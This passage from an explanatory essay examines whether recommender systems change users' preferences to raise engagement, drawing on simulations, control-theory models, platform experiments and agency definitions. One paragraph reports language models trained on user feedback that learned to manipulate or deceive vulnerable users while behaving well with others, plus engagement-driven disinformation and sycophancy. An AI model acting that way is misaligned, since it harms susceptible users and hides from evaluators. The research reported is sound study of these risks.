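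Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering strictly requires a second recommender, trained where articles don't affect preferences. They didn't report one, but the middle phase is hard to explain as anything other than exploiting user tampering. By then the policy had already identified the user, and right-wing articles weren't a good way to get immediate clicks. The centrist user was also a partial control, since the policy couldn't polarise that user and didn't go through the same phases.

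Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder recommender, which picked articles at random for the first ten steps and then kept to whichever source had the best click rate. It earned a similar total reward, which they took as a sign that safe policies can do about as well. But about three of the ten random articles would oppose the views of a left-wing or right-wing user, so this recommender also polarised people, though by accident. Its reward therefore doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would get without changing people's views.

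### Estimating the shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could detect such a policy before using it on anyone. They trained a model on records of users' past behaviour to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. Designers choose some "safe" shifts for comparison, such as how preferences would develop without interference from the system, and can then train the recommender with a penalty for moving users' preferences away from those safe shifts.

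Suppose someone's interest in politics would rise from 20 to 25 points in a year without interference, and the model predicts a rise to 60 under the new recommender. The penalty would apply to the 35-point difference. Unlike a frozen model of the person's original opinions, this method allows for the 5 points of change that would have happened anyway.

In their simulations, the predictions were good enough to be useful, and recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour while still generating engagement. This first demonstration showed that the method can work, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had programmed the simulated users, so they could compare the model's estimates with the true preferences. A company can check its estimates only against clicks, and the recommenders it most needs to evaluate may behave unlike anything in its records.

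Later work has tried to correct a recommender while it runs. The summary of related research in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) describes a system by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that uses live click data to balance engagement against polarisation. The system's guarantees hold for a network in which opinions follow one particular mathematical model, so it too relies on an assumption about how people change.

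### Opinions in a closed loop

Control theorists usually write equations for the user and the recommender together and work out where the loop settles. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, did this for one reader of a news site. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes the 2018 model as one of the first of this kind.

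The reader's opinion lies between −1 and 1, and each article takes a position of either −1 or 1. The equations are

next opinion = α × first opinion + β × current opinion + γ × article

chance of a click = ½ + ½ × current opinion × article

where α, β and γ add up to 1. The first term pulls readers back towards the opinion they started with, which was missing from the toy model in which opinions ran to the ends of the scale. The second equation is confirmation bias, since readers click more on articles they agree with.

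The recommender keeps a record of the click rate for each position. It shows the position with the higher rate most of the time and the other with a small probability ε. If positive articles dominate, the average article is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. The opinion stops moving, on average, when the next opinion equals the current one, which gives

final opinion = (α × first opinion + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

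In one of their simulations α and γ were 0.15, β was 0.7, ε was 0.05 and the reader started at 0.3. The formulas then give these long-run averages:

| Articles shown | Final opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half positive, half negative | 0.15 | 50% |
| 95% positive | 0.60 | 77% |
| 95% negative | −0.30 | 63.5% |

A reader who starts mildly in favour can therefore end up mildly against. If the reader happens to ignore the first positive article and click the first negative one, the recommender switches to negative articles, which can shift the reader's opinion until negative articles do get more clicks than positive ones. With these settings, either outcome is possible for anyone who starts between −0.9 and 0.9.

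Rossi and colleagues found that recommendations usually made opinions more extreme, and that the recommender got more clicks when this happened. If the reader's opinion had stayed at 0.3, showing 95% positive articles would have raised the click rate from 50% to 63.5%. The shift in the reader's opinion to 0.6 accounts for the other half of the gain, from 63.5% to 77%.

This preference shift increases clicks, but it isn't preference manipulation, because the rule uses only past click rates. A system that selected articles for their effect on later clicks would move this reader's opinion to 0.6, where the click rate is 77%. The rule sometimes moves it to −0.3 and keeps it there, even though this gets fewer clicks. More randomness would reduce both the shift and the clicks. If the recommender showed the less popular position a quarter of the time, the final opinion would fall from 0.6 to 0.4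 and the click rate from 77% to 60%.

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to many users who also influence one another. The recommender shows everyone the same item, with a position between 0 and 1, and engagement falls with the squared distance between the item and each user's opinion. The paper compares a "model-free" version, which maximizes immediate engagement by always showing the average of the users' current opinions, with one that knows exactly how opinions will respond and plans 50 steps ahead. No company could have such knowledge, but the second version gives an upper limit on how much foresight could increase engagement.

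In 1,000 simulations of 20 users each, foresight always increased engagement, but only slightly. The researchers measured shifts against the opinions users would have reached with no recommender. In the sparsest networks, the average shift was 0.5%, but the largest was 92.5% with foresight and 91.6% without it. Shifts were much smaller in networks where users had more connections.

A made-up case with two users shows why foresight adds so little. One is a radical whose opinion is always 0. The other starts at 0.8 and ends up halfway between 0.8 and the item the recommender keeps showing. The model-free version settles on an item at 0.27, midway between the two users' final opinions, and brings the second user down to 0.53. The version with foresight shows an item at 0.16, which brings the second user to 0.48. This item matches the second user slightly less well, but it improves the overall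 match by pulling that user closer to the radical, whose opinion can't change. Most of the second user's shift, from 0.8 to 0.53, happens without any planning.

Sprenger and colleagues simulated a similar case with six users, one of them a fixed radical whom the others ignored. Foresight mattered more here, improving the final engagement score by 57% and making the average shift 24.9% larger. The recommender moved the other users towards the radical because that made it easier to please everyone with one item. This incentive would be weaker on a platform that can choose a different item for each person.

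### Too much weight on engagement

A company that worries about these shifts could add a penalty for extreme opinions to its objective. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines when such a penalty is enough. The paper's recommender chooses recommendations to minimise an objective summed over time. This objective falls with engagement and rises with extreme opinions, strong recommendations, and the distance between people's opinions and where those opinions would settle without the recommender.

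For one user and one topic, with 0 as the neutral opinion, the cost at each moment is

qx² − wxu + ru²

where x is the opinion and u is the recommendation. The weight on engagement is w, the penalty on opinions is q, and the penalty on strong recommendations is r. We can rewrite the cost as

r(u − wx/2r)² + (q − w²/4r)x²

The recommender can always make the first part zero by choosing u = wx/2r. If w² is less than 4qr, the second part is positive, so it still penalizes extreme opinions, and the best recommendations let the opinion return to neutral. Mariano and Frasca prove a similar condition for whole networks with several topics. If engagement has too much weight, the guarantee no longer holds.

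A simplified version of one of their examples has q = 9, r = 1 and w = 6. Here w² equals 4qr, so the cost reduces to (u − 3x)². A recommender that always shows something three times as extreme as the user's opinion has a cost of zero, the lowest possible. The opinion changes at a rate of −2x + u, which becomes x when u = 3x, so an opinion of 0.1 grows to 0.27 after one unit of time, 0.74 after two and 2.0 after three. The formula still includes a penalty on extreme opinions, but the reward for engagement cancels it. With w = 5, extreme opinions would have a cost and the opinion would return to neutral.

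In other examples no best policy exists, because the recommender can keep getting closer to the lowest cost without ever reaching it. A longer follow-up, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for the distance between the recommendation and the user's current opinion. With a weight of 1, the penalty would fix the example above, since the new cost is 10x² − 8xu + 2u² and 8² is less than 4 × 10 × 2.

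The recommender in these models is given everyone's opinions and how they influence each other, and it calculates the best response. Nothing in the models learns, so the result comes from the objective itself, and better engineering would not help a company that had chosen the wrong weights for it.

The result also depends on the formula for engagement. The reward is the product of opinion and recommendation, so a perfect match at 2 counts four times as much as a perfect match at 1, and opinions have no upper limit. In the model by Sprenger and colleagues, a perfect match is worth the same anywhere on the scale, and they prove that final opinions stay within the range of the users' initial ones. The different formulas are the main reason that a recommender that maximises engagement pushes people outwards in one model and together in the other.

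### What the results owe to the simulated users

The users in these models simply react. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models users who have a strategy for when to click. A user's opinion moves towards an item when they click on it and drifts back towards its original position when they ignore it. In the main example, a user's opinion starts at −1 and the platform always recommends an item at 1. If the user always clicks, their opinion ends up at about 0.38. If they click less and less, it returns to −1, but they eventually stop using the recommendations. A third kind of user cuts back only after drifting more than 0.1 from −1, and can keep some of the enjoyment without a lasting change of opinion.

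The users in this example are extremely impressionable and recover very fast. One click takes them from −1 to 0.1, and ignoring the next three items brings them back to about −0.9. The proofs also assume that the platform keeps recommending the same item whatever the user does, so they don't show how well resistance would work against a recommender that adapts. The strategy would fail completely for the readers in the model by Rossi and colleagues, because a headline changes their opinion whether or not they click on it.

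The models differ even in the direction of the effect. Suppose a left-wing user sees a right-wing article. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, the user becomes keener on left-wing articles, an assumption based on studies of real social media users. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, the user moves to the right, and on the toy news site, interest in right-wing articles goes up. If the policy that learned to polarise people were used on the readers in the Rossi model, its middle phase would lose clicks and make left-wing readers more moderate.

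These simulations can't show whether YouTube or X changes anyone's preferences, but they can refute general claims about algorithms, because one counterexample is enough. They show that a learner trained only to forecast can still benefit from changing its audience, because an outer process can select for learners that do so. They also show that a system can cause large shifts without planning ahead.

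We can also use them to calculate how impressionable people would have to be. If the recommender shows the strong left user one right-wing article and then 29 left-wing ones, it loses 0.3 of a click on the right-wing article. It makes up for this if the article raises the user's clicking on left-wing articles by at least 2.6%. In an episode of 300 articles, a rise of 0.25% would be enough. But both figures assume that the effect never wears off. If half of it disappeared with each further article, the initial rise would have to be about 38%, however long the episode lasted. How long the effect lasts therefore matters at least as much as its size, and researchers can measure both in real people.

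### Language models trained on user feedback

Researchers have since tested the same mechanism in chatbots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test on typical users would probably have missed the problem. Again, the researchers had chosen how susceptible these users were. *Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and James Zou, 2025) trained language models to write social media posts for simulated audiences, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. A case with real users came in April 2025,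 when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

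## What experiments on real platforms show

Researchers can choose how impressionable simulated users are, but they have to measure it in real people, usually by changing what a random group sees and comparing that group with one whose feeds stay the same. Such experiments provide fairly good evidence on whether ranking raises engagement, and some evidence on whether it changes opinions, mostly about American politics. It is much harder for outsiders to learn whether a platform selects posts because of how those posts change users.

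### Ranked and unranked feeds

The simplest experiment replaces a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta did this for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that people with the chronological feed were less active and spent substantially less time on both platforms. In Twitter's internal tests, people also spent more time with the ranked feed, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

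Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. Their paper, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, is the one described in Nature Asia's press release. X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could randomly assign each participant to one and pay them to keep it for about seven weeks. The main results come from 4,965 active American users.

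Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. If engagement follows a bell curve, this would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered the index by about 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The index is based on people's own reports of their use of X, so it is less precise than the platform's logs would be.

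These experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else kept theirs. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if all users switched to a chronological feed. On average, each user would retweet 1.5 fewer posts, but engagement would rise in about a third of the months studied. In this model, people with a chronological feed see only influential accounts they have already retweeted. This leaves out accounts they might have discovered, so the estimate is much less certain than the experimental results.

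A ranked feed can beat a chronological one without coming close to the highest possible engagement. To find out whether a company has reached the top of the hill, one can push its ranking in several directions and see whether engagement falls each time. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did something close to this, although their purpose was to reduce political hostility. Their 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives:

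- Move posts up if they show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Do the same, but also move insults and moral outrage down.
- Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both sides to value.
- Add news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Averaged over the five alternatives, active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The Facebook result is what one would expect if the company's own ranking already came close to maximizing active time. On X, four of the five alternatives seem to have increased the time people spent, and only the one with posts chosen to appeal to both sides reduced it.

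This is evidence that X had not maximised time on its site. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. X's staff may have been trying to increase phone use or something else that the extension couldn't record. They may also have been trying to increase time on the site but not yet found the best ranking.

### What people say they want to see

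People might spend longer with a ranked feed because it shows them more of what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, while the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

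Users rated tweets in the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the party the reader opposed (by 0.24). Reading the ranked feed's political tweets left users feeling worse about that party.

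The ranked feed held people's attention without matching what they said they wanted much better, and for political tweets it matched worse. This can happen without any change in their tastes. If an infuriating tweet gets a lot of replies, a ranker that predicts replies will show it to people who would rather not have seen it.

Ranking by what people say they want could have problems too. Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts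 might do better.

### Changes in political opinion

Gauthier and colleagues also asked participants about politics. The table gives the effects of changing feeds, in standard deviations. In the four rows about political views, a positive number means a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.140 | −0.055 |
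| Policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Seeing the investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All these political views combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |

If the ranked feed influenced opinions only while people used it, switching it off should have moved opinions back. The last column shows no sign of this. None of the effects of switching it off was statistically significant, whereas switching it on had a significant effect on everything except partisanship and hostility.

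The likely explanation is that people followed new accounts. In the captured feeds, political activists wrote 27% of ranked posts and 22% of chronological ones, while news outlets wrote 11% of ranked posts and 27% of chronological ones. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years would probably have followed such accounts already, and turning off the ranking doesn't unfollow them.

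The two groups may also have been different to begin with. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which is not X's default, so the effects of switching the ranking on were measured in about 1,200 people. They were older and better educated than the rest, and they used X more often. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who look for a setting to turn off an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways the survey didn't measure.

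Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a large platform's own ranking causes users' preferences to shift. It is also unusual in measuring a taste as well as opinions, since choosing whom to follow is choosing what to see. The effects seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, and they were measured on X in 2023. A platform that promoted different content might shift different people, or shift people in the opposite direction.

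Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied hostile political posts on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In one experiment, participants saw their usual feeds for three days, and then the researchers moved flagged posts far down the feeds for a week. In a separate experiment, the researchers added extra flagged posts.

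The 1,256 people who finished rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The two changes are about the same size, although one group saw 91% fewer of these posts and the other only 23% more. If every post had the same effect, the first group should have changed more. However, the margins of error run from about 0.2 degrees to between 4 and 5, so the true effects may be quite different.

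In short surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no significant difference when they asked about emotions again after the experiment. The warmer feelings towards the other party were still measurable the day after the experiment ended, but the researchers did not measure them a month later.

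In the longer experiment by Stray and colleagues, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers compare this with an average increase of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States in recent decades. Their main index of hostility between parties changed by only 0.027 standard deviations, which just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study had ten main outcomes, and if the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one passing that threshold even if none had really changed. The result is more believable because all five alternative rankings moved the index in the same direction, although the comparisons aren't independent, since they share a control group.

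The changes made feeds less hostile, but they also slightly worsened the experiences people reported on the platforms, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

### Why some experiments find no change

Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram reduced engagement, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months. Related experiments run with Meta reduced reshared posts, political advertisements or posts from like-minded sources, and Stray and colleagues report that these changes had no detectable effect on political attitudes either.

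These experiments removed something from people who had used ranked feeds for years, and the results on X suggest that this approach can miss earlier effects. If a ranked feed leads someone to follow 20 new accounts in their first year, switching it off in the fifth year leaves them following all 20. The comparison then finds very little, even if those accounts changed the person's views a great deal. This explanation is plausible for Facebook and Instagram, but researchers would have to switch a ranked feed *on* there to test it.

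Chronological feeds also change many things at once. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that they increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and reduced uncivil content on Facebook. If untrustworthy posts make people more hostile and civil posts make them less hostile, the two effects could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter, which may be why they found an effect in a week.

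Experiments can also change recommendations less than their descriptions suggest. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three, people began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Two of the four recommendations in the balanced version agreed with the last video and two opposed it, while in the slanted version three agreed and one opposed.

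In the slanted version, each list favored the view in the last video watched, so choosing an opposing video slanted the next list the other way. If a viewer picks at random from these lists, the chance that a video agrees with the first one is 75% for the second video, 62.5% for the third, about 56% for the fourth and about 53% for the fifth. The average is 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version.

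The differences were also modest. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and for conservatives the difference was 12 points toward conservative videos. Each participant made four choices, so these differences amount to a quarter to half of one video. Most of the effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable from zero, which is not very surprising. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in a conservative direction.

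The starting video did affect moderates' opinions, however. Those who started with a conservative video ended up with different views from those who started with a liberal one, and these differences were two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the recommendations that the researchers could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues caution that sessions averaging 23 minutes can't rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small number of vulnerable people. But their results do count against the idea that a few slanted recommendations will quickly radicalise an ordinary viewer.

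The participants' own choices also mattered. Every group of liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. An experiment that forces everyone to watch the same video measures its effect on people who would never have opened it. On a real platform, the people who see the most partisan videos are largely those who already agree with them, so their views have less room to change.

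Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of users' choices from the effect of YouTube's recommendations. They selected 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right channels, from a panel of Americans. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then kept copying the person, while the others watched only what YouTube recommended, for example by always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar.

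On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the accounts that copied the person. The difference was largest for the histories with the most far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that if YouTube's recommendations have any influence, it is a moderating one, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing these viewers towards more extreme videos than they would choose. But the researchers treat the videos a person watched as a measure of their preferences, even though that person was seeing YouTube's recommendations while choosing them. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right channels, the researchers would count that taste as the person's own. The automated accounts also have no tastes to change, so the experiment measures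 what YouTube recommends but not how the recommendations affect people.

More generally, the effects these studies measure aren't necessarily the ones that could increase engagement. Someone's opinion of the minimum wage may not affect how long they watch videos, while a new fondness for bread videos could keep them watching without changing their answers to a political survey. The experiments on political attitudes weren't designed to measure how much seeing one item changes the chance that someone reacts to another, or how long that change lasts.

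Small experiments also can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because participants see posts by people who are still writing for the old ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility further, because journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to it. This is reasonable, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, as they have learned to write posts that solicit replies on X.

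### Users who train their feeds

Users also influence recommenders, and some do so deliberately. Cen (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a custom-built music player. The experiment varied what participants were told about how its recommendations worked and their incentives to care about later songs, to see whether their behaviour would change. The paper concludes that acting strategically is common. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid seeing too many of them in future.

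A recommender can respond quickly to such efforts. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts with far-right viewing histories switch to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of an account that had always watched moderate content. The home page changed more slowly, particularly for accounts with a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. This fits a serving loop in which new reactions replace old ones in the ranker's inputs. It doesn't show that the ranker was maximising anything, because a fixed rule that recommended videos similar to the last 30 would have produced much the same result.

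Some users may therefore be controlling their feeds in Powers's sense. Suppose someone wants no more than one political post in ten. When the feed shows three in ten, they scroll past every political post, even the interesting ones, until the share drops. The share of political posts is the controlled variable, one in ten is the reference value, and skipping posts is the action. A researcher could test this by adding political posts to the feed and checking whether the person skips them more often, then stops once the share returns to normal.

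This makes preference shifts harder to measure from clicks. If someone who used to finish every baking video begins to skip half of them, a company might conclude that they have lost interest. But they may like baking as much as ever and want some variety. A company might also see a new interest where there isn't one, since a person can click on science news because they want to become someone who reads it. Given Cen's results, researchers need to ask people what they like, or let them make choices that they know won't affect later recommendations.

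Deliberate resistance could also hide an effect. If a feed tends to draw people towards angry political posts and half of them respond by avoiding such posts, the average change may be close to zero even though the feed affected everyone. Still, many people in Cen's survey did not report acting strategically, and users can correct only the changes they notice. The people who followed conservative activists after switching to X's ranked feed may not have attributed this to X.

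### Whether platforms select for the shift

X's ranked feed increased engagement and changed opinions among the same group of people. Both effects could come directly from the posts, so this doesn't show that the feed changed opinions in order to increase engagement. An activist's post may get replies today and also persuade some readers. A ranker that predicts only today's replies would select that post even if it never persuaded anyone.

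Neither heavy use nor harm shows that a recommender changes people in order to increase engagement. A feed can increase use just by matching tastes that people already have, and it can make people angry or miserable even if that doesn't increase engagement. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, researchers would have to compare the recommender with one trained where recommendations couldn't affect later preferences.

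None of the experiments described here makes that comparison, and there may be no public study that does. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's ranking with no ranking, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's suggestions with what people actually watched. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* comes a little closer because it compares the videos that automated accounts received with a prediction of what TikTok would have recommended, based on public measures of popularity such as views, likes and shares. This tests whether popularity could explain a skew towards Republican videos. But a skew that popularity can't explain wouldn't show that TikTok gained anything from changing its users, because it might still come from the ranker's predictions for individual viewers or from a decision by the company.

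Some indirect evidence concerns political hostility. If hostility to the other party were an important reason for people to keep using X, a ranking that showed less of it should have reduced their time there. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, time on X went up. Piccardi and colleagues found that the posts they flagged as hostile got no more engagement than other political posts, and they detected no significant effect on time, reposts or likes when they changed how many of these posts people saw. However, ScienceBlog reports that in the final version of their study, published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

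Neither experiment separates the immediate appeal of the posts from the value to X of changing users' attitudes. A friendlier feed might be more enjoyable today but make people less keen to come back next year. Still, the two experiments together give little support to the theory that X profits from making its users hate the other party. They don't rule out other kinds of manipulation, such as encouraging a taste for short videos.

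The new follows on X matter because they changed later feeds and because X now rewards them. A predicted follow earns a post points whether or not it brings the user back, so by this test the ranker isn't manipulating anyone. But staff chose the weight for follows, and if they did so because tests showed that people who follow more accounts return more often, then the company loop has selected posts for their lasting effect on users. Most people would find this harmless when a gardener discovers other gardeners, but the same weight also rewards posts that lead people to follow conspiracy theorists.

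A company could test its own launches without training a second recommender. Suppose it gives ranker A to one group of users and ranker B to another for two months, and the groups end up spending 62 and 60 minutes a day on the app, respectively. The company then gives both groups ranker B, clears their viewing histories and restores the accounts they followed at the start. Any remaining difference in time spent should come from changes in the people.

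If the first group now averages 61 minutes and the second 60, the change in users accounts for one minute of ranker A's two-minute lead. Assuming the effects add up, ranker A itself accounts for the other minute, and staff would have chosen it even if users hadn't changed. But if the first group averages 63 minutes, the change in users adds three minutes and ranker A itself subtracts one. Staff who launched A because of its lead would then have rejected it if users hadn't changed. Researchers would still need surveys to establish whether the change was a new taste, a new belief or just a habit of opening the app.

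To test a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, researchers would need the deployed policy, its exact reward, its training software, and logs of what earlier versions showed to whom, with the probability of each choice. Ordinary logs can't separate a recommendation's effect on someone's taste from the taste that led to the recommendation, so the company would also have to show some users randomly chosen items for long enough to measure how their later reactions change. Researchers could then build a model of users in which recommendations don't change tastes, train new policies on it, and compare them with the deployed policy and with policies trained on a model that includes the effect.

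Outsiders can't do any of this with a browser extension. The extension used by Stray and colleagues received the top 30 to 50 items after the platform had chosen them. Piccardi and colleagues couldn't search X's full stock of posts, so the hostile posts they inserted came from other participants' feeds. Publishing the scoring code doesn't solve the problem either, because the code contains no record of how people's tastes changed after they saw a post.

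## Newer measures of goal-directedness

A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will make a cold room colder. It still switches its machine on when the temperature drops, but now each response increases the error. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, contrasts this thermostat with an agent that would keep succeeding after such a rewiring.

The cybernetic criteria mostly test whether a system holds something steady, which suits a thermostat better than a feed that maximises engagement. Newer measures, which don't need a reference value, either change the effects of a system's actions or test how well a proposed goal predicts its choices.

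### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

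Their main example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four. A mouse that learns of either change and switches to left has adapted its policy.

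Kenton and colleagues call this an intervention on a mechanism, where a mechanism is the rule by which one variable depends on others. The change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it. Moving the cheese in a single trial wouldn't count, because a mouse that learns only from earlier trials couldn't respond to the move.

In outline, their method for discovering agents is:

1. List the variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
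2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and see whether the rule behind some other variable changes in response.
3. Check that this rule stops responding when the variable it governs no longer affects anything. If so, the variable is a decision.
4. To find the goal, cut each candidate off from everything it affects. If the decision still responds to changes in that candidate's mechanism, the candidate matters for its own sake.

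The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Its position is therefore a means to its goal, the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change. Real learners adapt more slowly and less well, so a failure to adapt is weaker evidence against a goal than successful adaptation is for one.

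This definition covers maximisers. If football videos become more engaging than cooking videos and the feed switches to football, it has adapted, whether or not it had a target for viewing time. But a regulator that aims for exactly ten minutes of viewing would also adapt its choices. The method can therefore show that a system's choices depend on how they affect viewing time without showing whether the system seeks more of it or a fixed amount. To find out which, an auditor still has to see what the feed does when viewing time rises above the supposed target.

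The thermostat passes Powers's test because it holds a temperature steady against disturbances, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt to the air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. Ashby's homeostat seems to qualify without its designer, since it found new settings after the operator reversed a connection.

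Most policies trained with reinforcement learning are like the thermostat. They would change only if engineers retrained them, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. By the same reasoning, a ranker with fixed weights isn't an agent while it is serving recommendations. If it changes the topic after someone skips three videos, it is applying the same rule to a new input.

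The training loop of an ordinary ranker is a harder case, because it only corrects forecasts. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar system with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, so a diagram that treats it as the only agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. They call this incorrect, because the two parts together choose actions for the reward those actions bring.

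A ranker and a scoring formula divide the work in much the same way. If X's users began replying to posts they used to ignore, retraining would raise the predicted replies for those posts, and the formula would rank them higher. The training loop and the formula together are therefore an agent whose goal is the user's next reactions. This conclusion is more generous than the one reached under the 1943 criterion, and it seems right, provided nobody extends the goal to include next month's engagement.

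### A click model refitted to influenced users

According to the diagram in *Agent Incentives*, a recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions if its reward is the clicks predicted by a model of the original user. Kenton and colleagues ask where the click model comes from. Companies commonly fit such models to data from past users, whose clicks were already affected by what they saw.

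The earlier example of calm and angry posts shows why this matters. The calm posts always get 25 clicks. The intervention changes how people respond to angry posts, and the company then collects new logs and retrains.

| | Angry posts make people angrier | Angry posts leave people unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on angry posts in the logs | 30 | 20 |
| Prediction from a fixed model of the original user | 20 | 20 |
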